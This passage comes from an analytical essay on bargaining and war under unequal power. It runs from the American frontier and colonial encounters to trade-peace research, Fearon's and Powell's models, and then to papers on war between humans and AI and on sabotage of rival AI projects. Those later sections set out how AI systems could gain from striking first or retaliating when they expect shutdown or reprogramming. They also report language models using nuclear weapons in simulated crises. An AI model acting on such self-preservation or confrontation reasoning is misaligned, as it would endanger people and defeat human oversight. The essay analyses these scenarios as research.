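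*Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish, 2022) puts more weight on population and law. The early United States had little money and feared an invasion from Canada. Its Native opponents had bows that were more accurate than guns and quicker to reload, and by 1790 the federal government had concluded that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. The settler population then grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Using county data, Carlos and colleagues found that even a thin population of settlers in a neighbouring county made a Native nation more likely to cede land in a given decade. Many settlers moved onto land illegally, and from 1830 Congress increasingly allowed them to buy it at the minimum price. Supreme Court decisions meanwhile reduced Native nations from sovereign owners to "domestic dependent" nations.

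The American frontier is therefore better evidence about power in general than about technology. Railways and better guns mattered a great deal by the 1860s, but the balance of power had begun to shift decades earlier, when the two sides' weapons were much more evenly matched. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains dates the shift to the years after 1812 and attributes it to population.

### Peaceful sales on worsening terms

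Battle counts leave out much of what Native nations lost. Carlos and colleagues studied 1,855 present-day counties where a Native nation ceded land between 1790 and 1871. In 65 percent of them, the first cession came before 1840, while treaties still outnumbered battles, in what appears in Anderson and McChesney's figures as a period of trade.

The terms of the treaties were also getting worse. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used a computer to compare the language of around 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911. He placed them on a scale from conciliatory, with words such as "peace" and "friendship", to harsh, with words like "relinquish" and "reservation". The language became harsher from the 1820s, about twenty years before the Mexican War. The 1871 reform, which changed who negotiated for the United States, made little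 difference.

The model predicts this sequence if both sides recognise a shift in power. They can still agree on a price, but the price falls. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested the idea on treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less. Sellers also couldn't look for a better offer, because from 1790 only the federal government could legally buy Indian land. DiLorenzo gives the example of the Santee Sioux, who in 1851 sold 24 million acres in Minnesota for $1.41 million, or about six cents an acre, when the government's minimum price for public land was $1.25. The government failed to pay what it had promised, and a war followed in 1862.

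Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, argue that the stronger side need not choose between raiding and trading, because it can use violence to get a better price. In their model, settlers first choose a level of violence, which includes threats and settling in ways that drive away game animals and spread disease. The Indigenous people then choose how much to resist. The settlers then offer the Indigenous people a payment for the land, and if they refuse, the two sides go to war.

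A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a people values its land at 100, has a 40 percent chance of keeping it in a war, and would lose 10 by fighting. Refusing to sell is worth 30 to them. If they have little use for settlers' money and goods, so that a payment of 1 is worth only 0.5 to them, the settlers must pay at least 60. Now suppose the settlers first drive away the game and weaken the people, whose chance of keeping the land falls to 30 percent. Refusing is now worth 20, and a payment of 40 is enough. The settlers gain if the coercion costs them less than 20, and the transfer is still recorded as a sale.

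In the model, trade also keeps the strong peaceful by letting them pay the weaker side less for its land. If the people come to depend on settlers' goods, so that a payment of 1 is worth 1 to them, the original price falls from 60 to 30. Buying becomes more attractive than fighting, so war is less likely. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo find that if outside activists make it easier for the weaker side to resist, the settlers also use less violence, but they pay more. This result is theoretical, and the paper illustrates it with historical examples but doesn't test it statistically.

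Even an agreed price protected the sellers only if the buyers kept the bargain. In 1851, more than 100 Native nations in California signed 18 treaties, giving up about 66.5 million acres and keeping about 8.5 million. The Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator John Weller explained that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that the whole army couldn't have kept miners off it. The federal government was far stronger than the Native nations but could not or would not restrain its own citizens.

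### Four other encounters

Comparing cases from elsewhere helps separate the effect of technology from the effect of the stronger side's aims. The four cases below also differ in many other ways, and they can't show how common each outcome was.

| | What the stronger side wanted | What affected the cost of force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Peru, from 1519 | Gold and silver, then tribute and labour | Local allies, epidemics, civil war | Conquest |
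| Hudson's Bay Company, 1670–1870 | Furs | Few employees, dependence on hunters | Long-lasting trade |
| Congo Free State, 1885–1908 | Ivory and rubber | Rifles, steamers, African recruits | Forced labour |
| Ethiopia, 1896 | A colony | A large army with imported rifles | Independence |

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. Steel weapons, armour and horses let small Spanish forces defeat much larger ones in open battle, but these advantages weren't enough to hold a city. In 1520 the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire, drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city the following year with tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local enemies of the Mexica, after smallpox had killed many of its defenders. The Tlaxcalans received privileges for their help, but they also became Spanish subjects.

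In Peru in 1532, just after a civil war, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with only 168 men. Atahualpa paid a huge ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him anyway. He had nothing comparable left to sell, much like the humans in Salib and Goldstein's argument who could sell their resources only once. Soldiers and private investors bore most of the risk of these expeditions, so the Spanish crown had little to lose. Technology gave the conquerors a large advantage, but they would probably have found it much harder to conquer millions of people without allies and disease.

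The Hudson's Bay Company, an English trading company, depended on Cree and other Indigenous hunters for beaver furs. The hunters knew where to find beaver and how to bring the furs hundreds of miles to the company's posts, where the few hundred Europeans often relied on them for food as well. Robbing the hunters would have brought in one season's furs and put future supplies at risk. The hunters could also sell to French traders, and the economists Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis have found that the company paid more where French competition was stronger. When smallpox spread across the Plains in 1837, company traders vaccinated many of the people they dealt with, which also helped protect the company's business.

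But this restraint depended on what the company wanted. In 1870 it transferred its claim to the territory to Canada for £300,000 and a share of the land, without the consent of the people who lived there. Canada wanted farms and a railway, and it soon moved many of these people onto reserves. Yudkowsky observes that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on. His point describes Canada after 1870 better than the company in the two centuries before.

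The Congo Free State, the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, also wanted forest products that local people were best able to collect. Demand for tyres was driving up the price of rubber, and gathering it from wild vines took a lot of work. Leopold's government claimed the forest's produce and prevented villagers from selling to rival traders. Its agents took hostages, burned villages, and killed or mutilated people to make others work. Rifles, river steamers and an army of African recruits under European officers made this easy. Estimates of deaths from violence, hunger and disease run into the millions, but no reliable census exists.

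Both the Hudson's Bay Company and Leopold needed local labour, so the value of that labour can't explain why the company traded and Leopold enslaved people. The hunters had weapons and rival buyers, and the company had almost no army. The Congolese villagers had few alternatives and faced a state with modern rifles. This fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that better alternatives for workers tend to reduce coercion, while demand for their output tends to increase it. Leopold lost the colony to the Belgian state in 1908 after an international campaign against the abuses, so the pressure for change came largely from outsiders.

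Ethiopia kept its independence while European powers conquered most of Africa. Italy claimed the country as a protectorate under a treaty whose Italian and Amharic versions differed. The emperor Menelik II had bought large numbers of modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italy. At Adwa in 1896, his army of perhaps 100,000 defeated an Italian-led force of fewer than 20,000, and Italy recognised Ethiopian independence. Trade had protected Ethiopia mainly by making it harder to defeat, since the prospect of losing a customer did not stop Italy from attacking. Rifles and numbers were no longer enough in 1935, when Italy invaded again with aircraft and poison gas. It occupied the capital the following year.

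### Does trade between states prevent war?

Salib and Goldstein suggest that the gains from trade may explain why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war, and why countries that respect minorities' economic rights tend to have less internal conflict. Good evidence supports both patterns, but most of it comes from relationships very different from those on the frontier or in the Congo.

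The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of states, first for the years 1950 to 1985 and later for a period starting in 1885. They measured each state's trade with the other as a share of its national income and used the lower of the two figures, because the state that depends less on the trade is freer to start a fight. Pairs with a higher figure had fewer military disputes, even after allowing for democracy, alliances, distance and relative power.

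This measure shows why the result may not extend to very unequal parties. Suppose two countries have incomes of 10,000 and 100, and the trade between them is worth 10. That trade is 10 percent of the smaller country's income but only 0.1 percent of the larger one's, so Oneal and Russett would count the pair as barely interdependent. Their finding gives the smaller country little reason to expect trade to protect it.

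The data also cover only recognised states. The Cherokee and the villagers of the Congo don't appear in them, so the study leaves out many cases in which the stronger side had an overwhelming lead. Oneal and Russett did find that states of very unequal power had fewer disputes with each other than closely matched states. That may be because the weaker state usually gives way, as many Native nations did when they signed harsher treaties.

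The economist Saumitra Jha found that South Asian towns that had been medieval ports were about five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 than other towns, even though they were more religiously mixed. Muslims had advantages in medieval Indian Ocean trade, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca helped maintain commercial contacts. The difference in rioting outlasted Muslim dominance of that trade by about two centuries. Jha attributes this persistence to local institutions for sharing the gains from exchange.

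This case is closer to the relationship between a strong party and a weak one, because a local majority could often have overpowered a trading minority. But the majority could not seize the minority's trading network or easily copy it. A mob could burn a merchant's warehouse but couldn't take over his contacts in Arabia. A stronger party that could build its own network would have had much less to lose by attacking the minority.

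Jha and the economist Moses Shayo also ran an experiment before Israel's 2015 election. They gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters were more likely than a control group to support parties that favoured the peace process. Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of countries or towns.

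The participants also belonged to the side with much greater military power, which makes the experiment unusually relevant. But Israeli assets had about the same effect as Palestinian ones, so the result doesn't show that people became more peaceful because they wanted to keep trading with the weaker side. The participants became more aware of the economic risks of conflict, including risks to their own country. In the trade-or-take comparison, this mainly raised their estimate of F, the cost of fighting, rather than T, the value of trade. A stronger party that expected a quick victory with little damage at home would learn less from owning shares. The experiment also measured votes and attitudes, and a government may still decide to fight despite them.

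### Dependence on one side only

Using data on states between 1870 and 1938, the political scientist Katherine Barbieri found that extensive trade ties made military disputes more likely, whether or not both sides depended on them equally. Moderate ties between mutually dependent partners were the most promising for peace. She disagrees with Oneal and Russett partly because she measured dependence by each partner's share of a country's total trade. By that measure, a poor country that traded very little would count as highly dependent if almost all its trade was with one neighbour. Neither her measure nor theirs captures how easily a country could replace its partner, which probably matters more in a crisis.

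One-sided dependence can also give the stronger party a way to coerce the weaker without fighting. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nazi Germany gained influence over south-eastern Europe by becoming the main customer for countries that would have struggled to find another. Germany could threaten to stop buying at little cost to itself. Studies of military disputes would miss most of this pressure, because the stronger country has no need to invade if the weaker one gives in to the threat.

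The economists Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that, between 1950 and 2000, trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. They explain that other trading partners can replace some of the trade a war would cut off. Suppose a country would lose 40 by cutting off trade with its neighbour. If it opens its markets and can replace three-quarters of that trade elsewhere, it would lose only 10 in trade by going to war with the neighbour, even though the neighbour produces as much as before.

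An AI system that could choose among many suppliers, or build machines to replace them, would have similarly little to lose by attacking any one of them. Wider trade can still help a weaker party if some of its new partners sell it weapons, as Menelik's did.

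## Bargaining in the shadow of war when power is unequal or shifting

Many Native American nations accepted worse and worse treaties because they expected to lose a war. In political scientists' bargaining theory of war, those treaties count as successes because both sides avoided the losses of fighting. The theory explains why even very unequal parties can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, and why they sometimes fight anyway, often because neither can rely on the other's promises when the balance of power is about to shift. The fourth premise of the argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful depends on promises remaining credible even then.

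### Deals that beat war

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states ever fight, given the losses war brings. However a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on the same outcome beforehand and avoid those losses. Each side's expectation of gaining from war is not enough to explain the fighting, because a deal could have given each of them even more.

Suppose sides A and B are dividing something worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and fighting leaves A worse off by a and B worse off by b, whoever wins. A expects p − a from war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B expects 1 − p − b, so it prefers a deal to fighting as long as A's share is smaller than p + b. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − a and p + b to war. This bargaining range has width a + b, so there is room for a deal whenever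 a + b is positive.

Trade that a war would interrupt counts as part of a and b. If A would lose trade worth 0.05, it will settle for a share 5 percentage points smaller than it otherwise would.

Fearon's result assumes that both sides know there is one true chance of A winning, that neither side likes to gamble, and that they can divide the prize in any proportion. He considers these assumptions fairly weak. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a deal is possible even when nobody can divide the prize, as with a throne. The two sides could draw lots for it with the same odds as a war and without the destruction. But the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the prize.

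Powell measures the cost of war as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys, written here as c. War is then worth p(1 − c) to A and (1 − p)(1 − c) to B, and A's share in a peaceful deal lies between p(1 − c) and p(1 − c) + c.

| | Even sides | Overwhelming lead |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning, p | 50% | 99% |
| Fraction destroyed, c | 20% | 1% |
| Value of war to A | 40% | 98.01% |
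| Value of war to B | 40% | 0.99% |
| A's share in peace | 40% to 60% | 98.01% to 99.01% |
| B's share in peace | 40% to 60% | 0.99% to 1.99% |

When the two sides are equally strong, even the worst peaceful deal for B gives it two-fifths of the prize. When the other side has an overwhelming lead, both sides still prefer peace, but B can get at most 1.99 percent. Peace is therefore possible even when power is extremely unequal, but it may protect almost nothing that the weaker side has.

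B may get less than 1.99 percent. In Powell's simplest model, one side makes a single offer that the other must accept or refuse, and the side making the offer keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If A makes the offer, B gets 0.99 percent.

The cost of making a deal could also eliminate such a narrow range. The model assumes this cost is zero, but A would have to negotiate with B and check that B kept its word. If that cost A more than 1 percent of the prize, A would do better to fight.

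### When nobody can rely on the deal

A commitment problem arises when both sides would prefer some deal to war, but one of them would later have a reason to break it. The standard example is preventive war, in which a declining power attacks a rising one while it still has the advantage.

Suppose two countries contest an income of 100 a year for two years. A war in the first year decides who gets the income in both years and destroys a tenth of that income. The declining country has a 70 percent chance of winning a war in the first year but would have only a 10 percent chance in the second.

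| | Declining country | Rising country |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 126 | 54 |
| Most generous peace the rising country would keep to | 119 | 81 |
| A binding 65–35 split in both years | 130 | 70 |

In the second year, the rising country can expect 81 from a war, because it would have a 90 percent chance of winning the 90 that would be left. It will therefore not accept less than 81 that year, whatever it promised earlier. Even if the rising country gives up the whole 100 in the first year, the declining country gets only 119 in total, compared with 126 from attacking immediately. So the declining country attacks, although a binding split would have been better for both.

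As Fearon emphasises, the declining country fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. It need not fear an invasion, and neither country has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

The rising country can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its own growth. If its chance of winning rose to only 80 percent, it could expect 72 from a war in the second year. The declining country could then get up to 128 from peace, so it would have no reason to attack. The rising country would end up with at least 72, instead of the 54 it could expect from war. But this works only if the declining country can see that the limit is real.

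### One threshold for several dangers

Powell extends this reasoning to infinitely many rounds. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining side attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than c/(1 − c).

The same threshold applies to the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than c/(1 − c), no division of the prize removes the temptation to attack.

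The same algebra also applies to overconfidence. If the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100 percent by over c/(1 − c), neither will accept what the other is willing to offer.

| Fraction of the prize that war destroys | 20% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the bargaining range, in percentage points | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Shift, first-strike advantage or excess confidence that can cause war, in percentage points | 25 | 11 | 1 |

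As in the earlier example of two unarmed parties who split an income by custom, peace is more fragile when war destroys less.

When war destroys only a hundredth of the prize, further growth by a party that already has a 99 percent chance of winning gives the weaker side no reason to attack, because that chance can rise by at most one percentage point, which is no more than the share war would destroy. But if the weaker side might recover from a 1 percent chance to a 3 percent chance, the stronger side has a reason to attack first. A dominant party may therefore be dangerous to a weak one that poses no threat yet but could pose a small one later.

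Some concessions shift the balance of power, as when a country gives up a mountain pass. In a later paper that Powell discusses, Fearon found that bargaining over such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. The stronger side makes a series of demands, each of which the other side is just willing to accept. A sudden jump in the odds can cause a war. Powell shows that when war destroys a fixed fraction c of the prize, the jump has to be at least c/(1 − c) to make war certain. The weaker party is therefore in danger even when change is gradual, because it may lose much of what it has without a war.

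Powell also describes a reason to attack that doesn't require a shift in power. Keeping an opponent deterred costs money every year, while a successful war would end the expense. If deterrence costs 5 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, the payments have a present value of 50, so a state might prefer a war that it expected to cost 30. President Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

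### Goldstein on war between humans and AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Goldstein also co-authored the proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights, but he is less optimistic about peace in this paper. He argues that information failures, power shifts and missing focal points would be unusually strong causes of war between humans and AI.

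An information failure is a disagreement about who would win, as in the earlier model of the American frontier. Developers test AI systems with benchmarks, but nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems would also have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and they might fight over control of computer networks, which has little precedent. Some human weapons, such as biological ones, may have no effect on software.

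Goldstein recognises that both sides could find the outcome of a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds, but he expects them to analyse evidence differently. He also thinks many humans would be overconfident because they have trouble imagining AI systems as anything but obedient tools. Suppose humans put their chance of winning at 70 percent and the AI systems put theirs at 60 percent. Together, these estimates exceed 100 percent by 30 points, so no deal would satisfy both sides unless they expected war to destroy at least 23 percent of the prize.

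Power shifts are the more serious problem, because knowing the facts doesn't solve them. AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more data and computing power, but Goldstein cites evidence that some abilities appear suddenly. If AI systems start to improve themselves, their power could grow even faster. Humans would then have a reason to attack early, and AI systems that expected this would have a reason to strike first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this as a game with a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. An AI system gains more from confrontation if it expects humans to try to shut it down soon.

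Some of the most important agreements that humans and AI systems could negotiate would themselves shift power. An AI system would become weaker if it agreed to an off-switch and stronger if humans let it improve itself. Partial agreements are possible, such as a cap on the computing power the system can use, but each one shifts power a little and may lead to further demands.

Goldstein's third cause of war concerns how a war might escalate. He gives these payoffs for a choice between limited war and total war, in which each side tries to incapacitate the other completely.

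| | Other side wages total war | Other side wages limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
| **Limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

This is a stag hunt. Limited war is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to wage limited war too. In wars between humans, both sides can often find an obvious limit, such as a river, a border, or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these limits focal points. They work best when both sides have something similar to protect. AI systems may have no civilians or cities of their own, and the data centres they run on may be inside human cities.

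The last of these three causes is probably the weakest. Fearon thinks two parties in a stag hunt could easily solve the problem by talking, if coordination were their only difficulty. Humans and AI systems that could negotiate a peace treaty could presumably also discuss which targets to spare. They might not trust each other to keep such an agreement, but that is a different problem, and a new focal point might not solve it.

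Goldstein suggests a remedy for each cause. Better tests, war games and research into how AI systems work would reduce disagreement about the odds. Limits on the growth of AI capabilities would reduce power shifts. Humans could create focal points by giving AI systems a territory of their own, possibly in Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a computing cluster. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a similar "price list" for nuclear war. Goldstein also recommends that humans trade more with AI systems and let them take part in democratic politics.

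Several of these remedies could interfere with one another. A territory would give both sides a border to respect, but it would also give the AI systems a base that humans could not easily inspect, which would be the kind of power shift he warns about. He also suggests building AI systems with very different designs so that they find it hard to unite against humans, but this would make it equally hard for them to reach an agreement that all of them would keep.

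Better information can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain of Hitler's aims, because it concluded that it could not live with them. An accurate test might similarly convince humans that they could still win, but only for one more year. Limiting the growth of AI capabilities looks more promising, because it would remove the reason for a preventive attack and not only the uncertainty about one. It works only if humans can enforce the limit, which would be much easier before AI systems reached human-level power than afterwards.

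Like his paper with Salib, Goldstein's argument covers only AI systems of moderate power. When the power gap is much larger, he writes, strategic models have "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side loses almost nothing in a conflict. The formula for the bargaining range still applies, but the range is so narrow that it offers the weaker side almost no protection.

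### Threats to destroy the prize

A side that would almost certainly lose a war may still be able to make victory worth much less by destroying its own crops, mines or machines. Suppose A again has a 99 percent chance of winning, but B could ensure that a war destroyed 60 percent of the prize instead of 1 percent. War would be worth only 39.6 percent of the prize to A, so B could get up to 60.4 percent in a peaceful deal, compared with 1.99 percent before.

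But the threat raises only the best deal B might get. The worst deal falls from 0.99 percent to 0.4 percent, because B also has less to gain from a war it wins. If A can make a final offer and refuse to negotiate further, B is slightly worse off than without the threat.

B also has to convince A that it would carry out the threat. Once an invasion has begun, A could offer to leave B 5 percent of the prize if B surrendered everything intact. B would rather have 5 percent than ruins, so it would give in if it believed the offer. A could foresee this and ignore the threat from the start.

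But the offer creates a commitment problem, because nothing would stop A from taking back the 5 percent later. If B expects to lose everything anyway, it loses nothing by destroying the prize, so its threat becomes believable. A weaker side's threat is therefore most credible when the conqueror cannot credibly promise mercy.

B could avoid this problem by making the destruction automatic, as the opaque box described earlier does on a small scale. But A might disable the system first, or the system could go off by accident.

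Reputation can also make a threat believable even when carrying it out would harm the side making it. Fearon suggests that Finland fought the Soviet Union and the Chechens fought Russia partly to show that they would be hard to subjugate. Finland lost territory but kept its independence. Such a reputation helps the weaker side only if it survives, so it would be of little use to humans facing an AI system that could eliminate them in a single attack.

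A credible threat to destroy something may not deter an attacker who is fighting for something else. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq threatened to destroy oil fields if the American-led coalition attacked. The coalition attacked anyway, and retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 Kuwaiti wells. Fearon argues that the coalition was fighting to stop Iraq from gaining too much control over the oil supply, and burning the wells did not give Iraq that control.

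The Dutch had more success in 1672, when they flooded a belt of their own farmland to stop a French invasion. But the flood protected them mainly by keeping the French army away from Amsterdam, so it did more to make fighting harder than to reduce the value of winning.

The threat also works badly for resources that are hard to ruin. Humans could wreck data centres and power stations, which would badly hurt an AI system that still depended on them, but they could do much less to ores or sunlight. A system that had built its own factories and power supply might lose little if the human ones were destroyed. Humans would suffer far more from losing their power grid, so they would find it hard to sustain the threat.

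The stronger side can also avoid triggering the threat by taking what it wants gradually. If A demands 2 percent of B's holdings, B is unlikely to burn the other 98 percent in response. B faces much the same choice when A makes its next demand.

A threat that works gives the stronger side a reason to remove it. If A has to guard against sabotage every year, it is in much the same position as Eisenhower, and it may decide that it would lose less by attacking once. A weaker side is safest if it can do great damage if attacked but has little to gain by doing damage at any other time.

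### Sabotage between states with unequal AI

States could also threaten to destroy each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to gain dominance by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch a nuclear attack if it expected to be destroyed in return.

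Sabotage could escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making these steps clear in advance and putting large data centres far from cities. That would also provide one of the focal points that Goldstein thinks a war with AI systems would lack.

A state with weaker AI might well carry out such a threat, because it would be preventing a shift in power that it could not reverse. Suppose its position is worth 40 to it now and would be worth only 5 if its rival succeeded. Successful sabotage would preserve its present position, but retaliation would reduce its payoff by 15 whether or not the sabotage worked. With a 60 percent chance of success, sabotage is worth 11, compared with 5 for doing nothing. With a 20 percent chance, it is worth −3, so the threat is not credible. Sabotage is worth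 at least as much as doing nothing only if its chance of success is at least about 43 percent.

The threat in this invented example may not last, because the leading state can use its improving AI to protect its own computers, which lowers the chance that sabotage will succeed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats to use missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. The weaker state therefore has to act while it still can, possibly before it knows whether the project is dangerous.

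AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* concerns this uncertainty. A missile launch is usually obvious, but a rival may have no reliable way to tell from outside how close a training run is to superintelligence. It may therefore act too late if it waits for proof, or attack an ordinary commercial project if it acts on suspicion. The leading state also has little reason to hold back if its rivals can't see its restraint and might attack anyway. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also doubts that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites other responses from RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including one on the changes MAIM would need to work as a deterrent.

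*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains a major difference between the two kinds of deterrence. In its account of a nuclear standoff, a state strikes first only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of the attack, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage the enemy would do in return. If I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 50 percent, the prize has to be worth more than 1,020. If π is 99 percent, a prize worth just over 20 is enough. Retaliation deters an attacker only if the victim's weapons are likely to survive the attack.

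The paper argues that the loser of a race to build artificial general intelligence would have no weapons to retaliate with, because the winner would dominate it in every field. It also argues that waiting would be unsafe, since a winner that lost control of its own AI could destroy both countries. The first claim is a strong assumption, because a country that fell behind in AI might keep its submarines and nuclear missiles for years, and the leader would have to be very confident of neutralising them. MAIM also relies on sabotage before the race is over, so it doesn't need the loser to be able to retaliate afterwards. But that makes it a threat of preventive attack, with the usual danger that a state will carry it out.

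How much risk a weaker state will take depends on what it expects to happen if it loses. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models when a ban on developing superintelligence would be in states' own interest, includes a "safe loss", in which a rival wins but the losing state remains safe. If a safe loss were worth 30 in the earlier example instead of 5, sabotage with a 60 percent chance of success would be worth only 21, and the state would do better to accept defeat. The leading state could therefore make sabotage less attractive by guaranteeing its rivals' safety, but only if they believed it would keep the guarantee after winning.

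A believable threat can persuade an opponent to attack first instead of backing down, so making threats more believable does not always make peace more likely. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models played the leaders of states in simulated nuclear crises. When two copies of Claude, whose threats were highly credible, played each other, they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and the game ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also made credible threats, used nuclear weapons by the sixth turn but kept playing until the fortieth. These two pairings are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but they illustrate this general weakness of deterrence.

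Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states would probably threaten sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, so it is sensible to make those threats more stable. This is a reasonable argument for clear warnings, inspections and remote data centres, but a weaker one for expecting peace, because a state may be willing to attack a rival's project without being able to judge when an attack is necessary.

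## Repeated trade and the proposal to give AI systems property and contract rights

Repeated trade is supposed to discourage an attack by making peace more valuable, whereas threats of sabotage do so by making the attack more harmful to the attacker. A party that attacks its trading partner gives up every future exchange with it. The third premise of the argument that trade keeps the strong peaceful is that the stronger party gives these exchanges enough weight when deciding whether to attack. How much weight they get depends on how large the trade is relative to the prize from attacking, and on what else the attacker could do with that prize.

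### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

Salib and Goldstein describe ordinary commerce as a "goods game". A buyer decides whether to pay and a seller decides whether to deliver, with no court to help either of them. Each gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one performs, that one gets nothing and the other gets 5. When they play only once, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so neither performs.

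Now suppose the same two traders meet every week, and each performs until the other fails to, then never performs again. Cheating brings in 5 this week and 1 in every later week, while honesty brings in 3 every week. With a discount factor of d, honesty is worth 3/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating if d is at least 0.5, so two moderately patient traders don't need a court to enforce their agreement.

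The folk theorem generalises this example. If a game goes on indefinitely and the players are patient enough, they can sustain as an equilibrium any pattern of play that gives each of them, on average, more than it could guarantee itself whatever the others did. The pattern holds because the others can punish anyone who departs from it. In the goods game, the players must not know which week will be the last. If they did, both would cheat that week, so neither would have a reason to be honest the week before, and so on back to the first week.

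The theorem also allows unfair trade. Suppose the seller delivers every week but the buyer pays only every other week, so the buyer averages 4 a week and the seller 1.5. The seller may accept this because it would get only 1 a week if trade broke down. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, but it requires more patience (d of at least about 0.84) because the seller is tempted to take a payment and not deliver.

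### When one player can end the game

Every punishment in the folk theorem comes from a player who is still there in the next round. If the buyer can kill the seller and take the stock, the seller can't punish the buyer by refusing to deliver. The theorem applies to games in which the players face the same choices every round, whatever happened before, so it doesn't cover games in which one player can eliminate the other.

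The attacker does lose the victim's future business, and sometimes that is enough to deter an attack. Salib and Goldstein mention the small cleaner fish that swim into the mouths of much larger fish and eat the debris on their teeth. A predator that swallowed its cleaner would gain one small meal and lose the cleaning. But a trading partner that owns land, power stations and data centres is much more tempting to rob than a cleaner fish, which owns nothing except its body.

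The loss of trade also has to fall on whoever decides to attack. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't recover a loan once the borrower was in prison. Portugal lost a great deal of trade, but the Inquisition kept what it had seized.

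### Why protection from harm is not enough

Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AI systems starts from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each side gets a payoff of 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Salib and Goldstein assume that any attack will be total, because a limited one would invite revenge. For example, an AI system that killed only the executive who tried to shut it down would then face retaliation from everyone else.

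They also think that AI companies have too little reason to hold back. A company gains by replacing a system that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent, but everybody bears the risk that the first system will retaliate. Laws that punish AI systems for misbehaving wouldn't help at this stage, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Salib and Goldstein model this right as a payoff transfer of 1,500 from humans to AI systems when the AI systems obey and humans exploit them. Each cell below gives the AI systems' payoff first.

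| | Humans exploit AI systems | Humans leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI systems obey** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI systems if the systems obey, and the systems do better by obeying if humans exploit them, so neither side attacks. But this peace depends on the exploitation, because the systems would gain 2,000 by attacking if humans left them alone.

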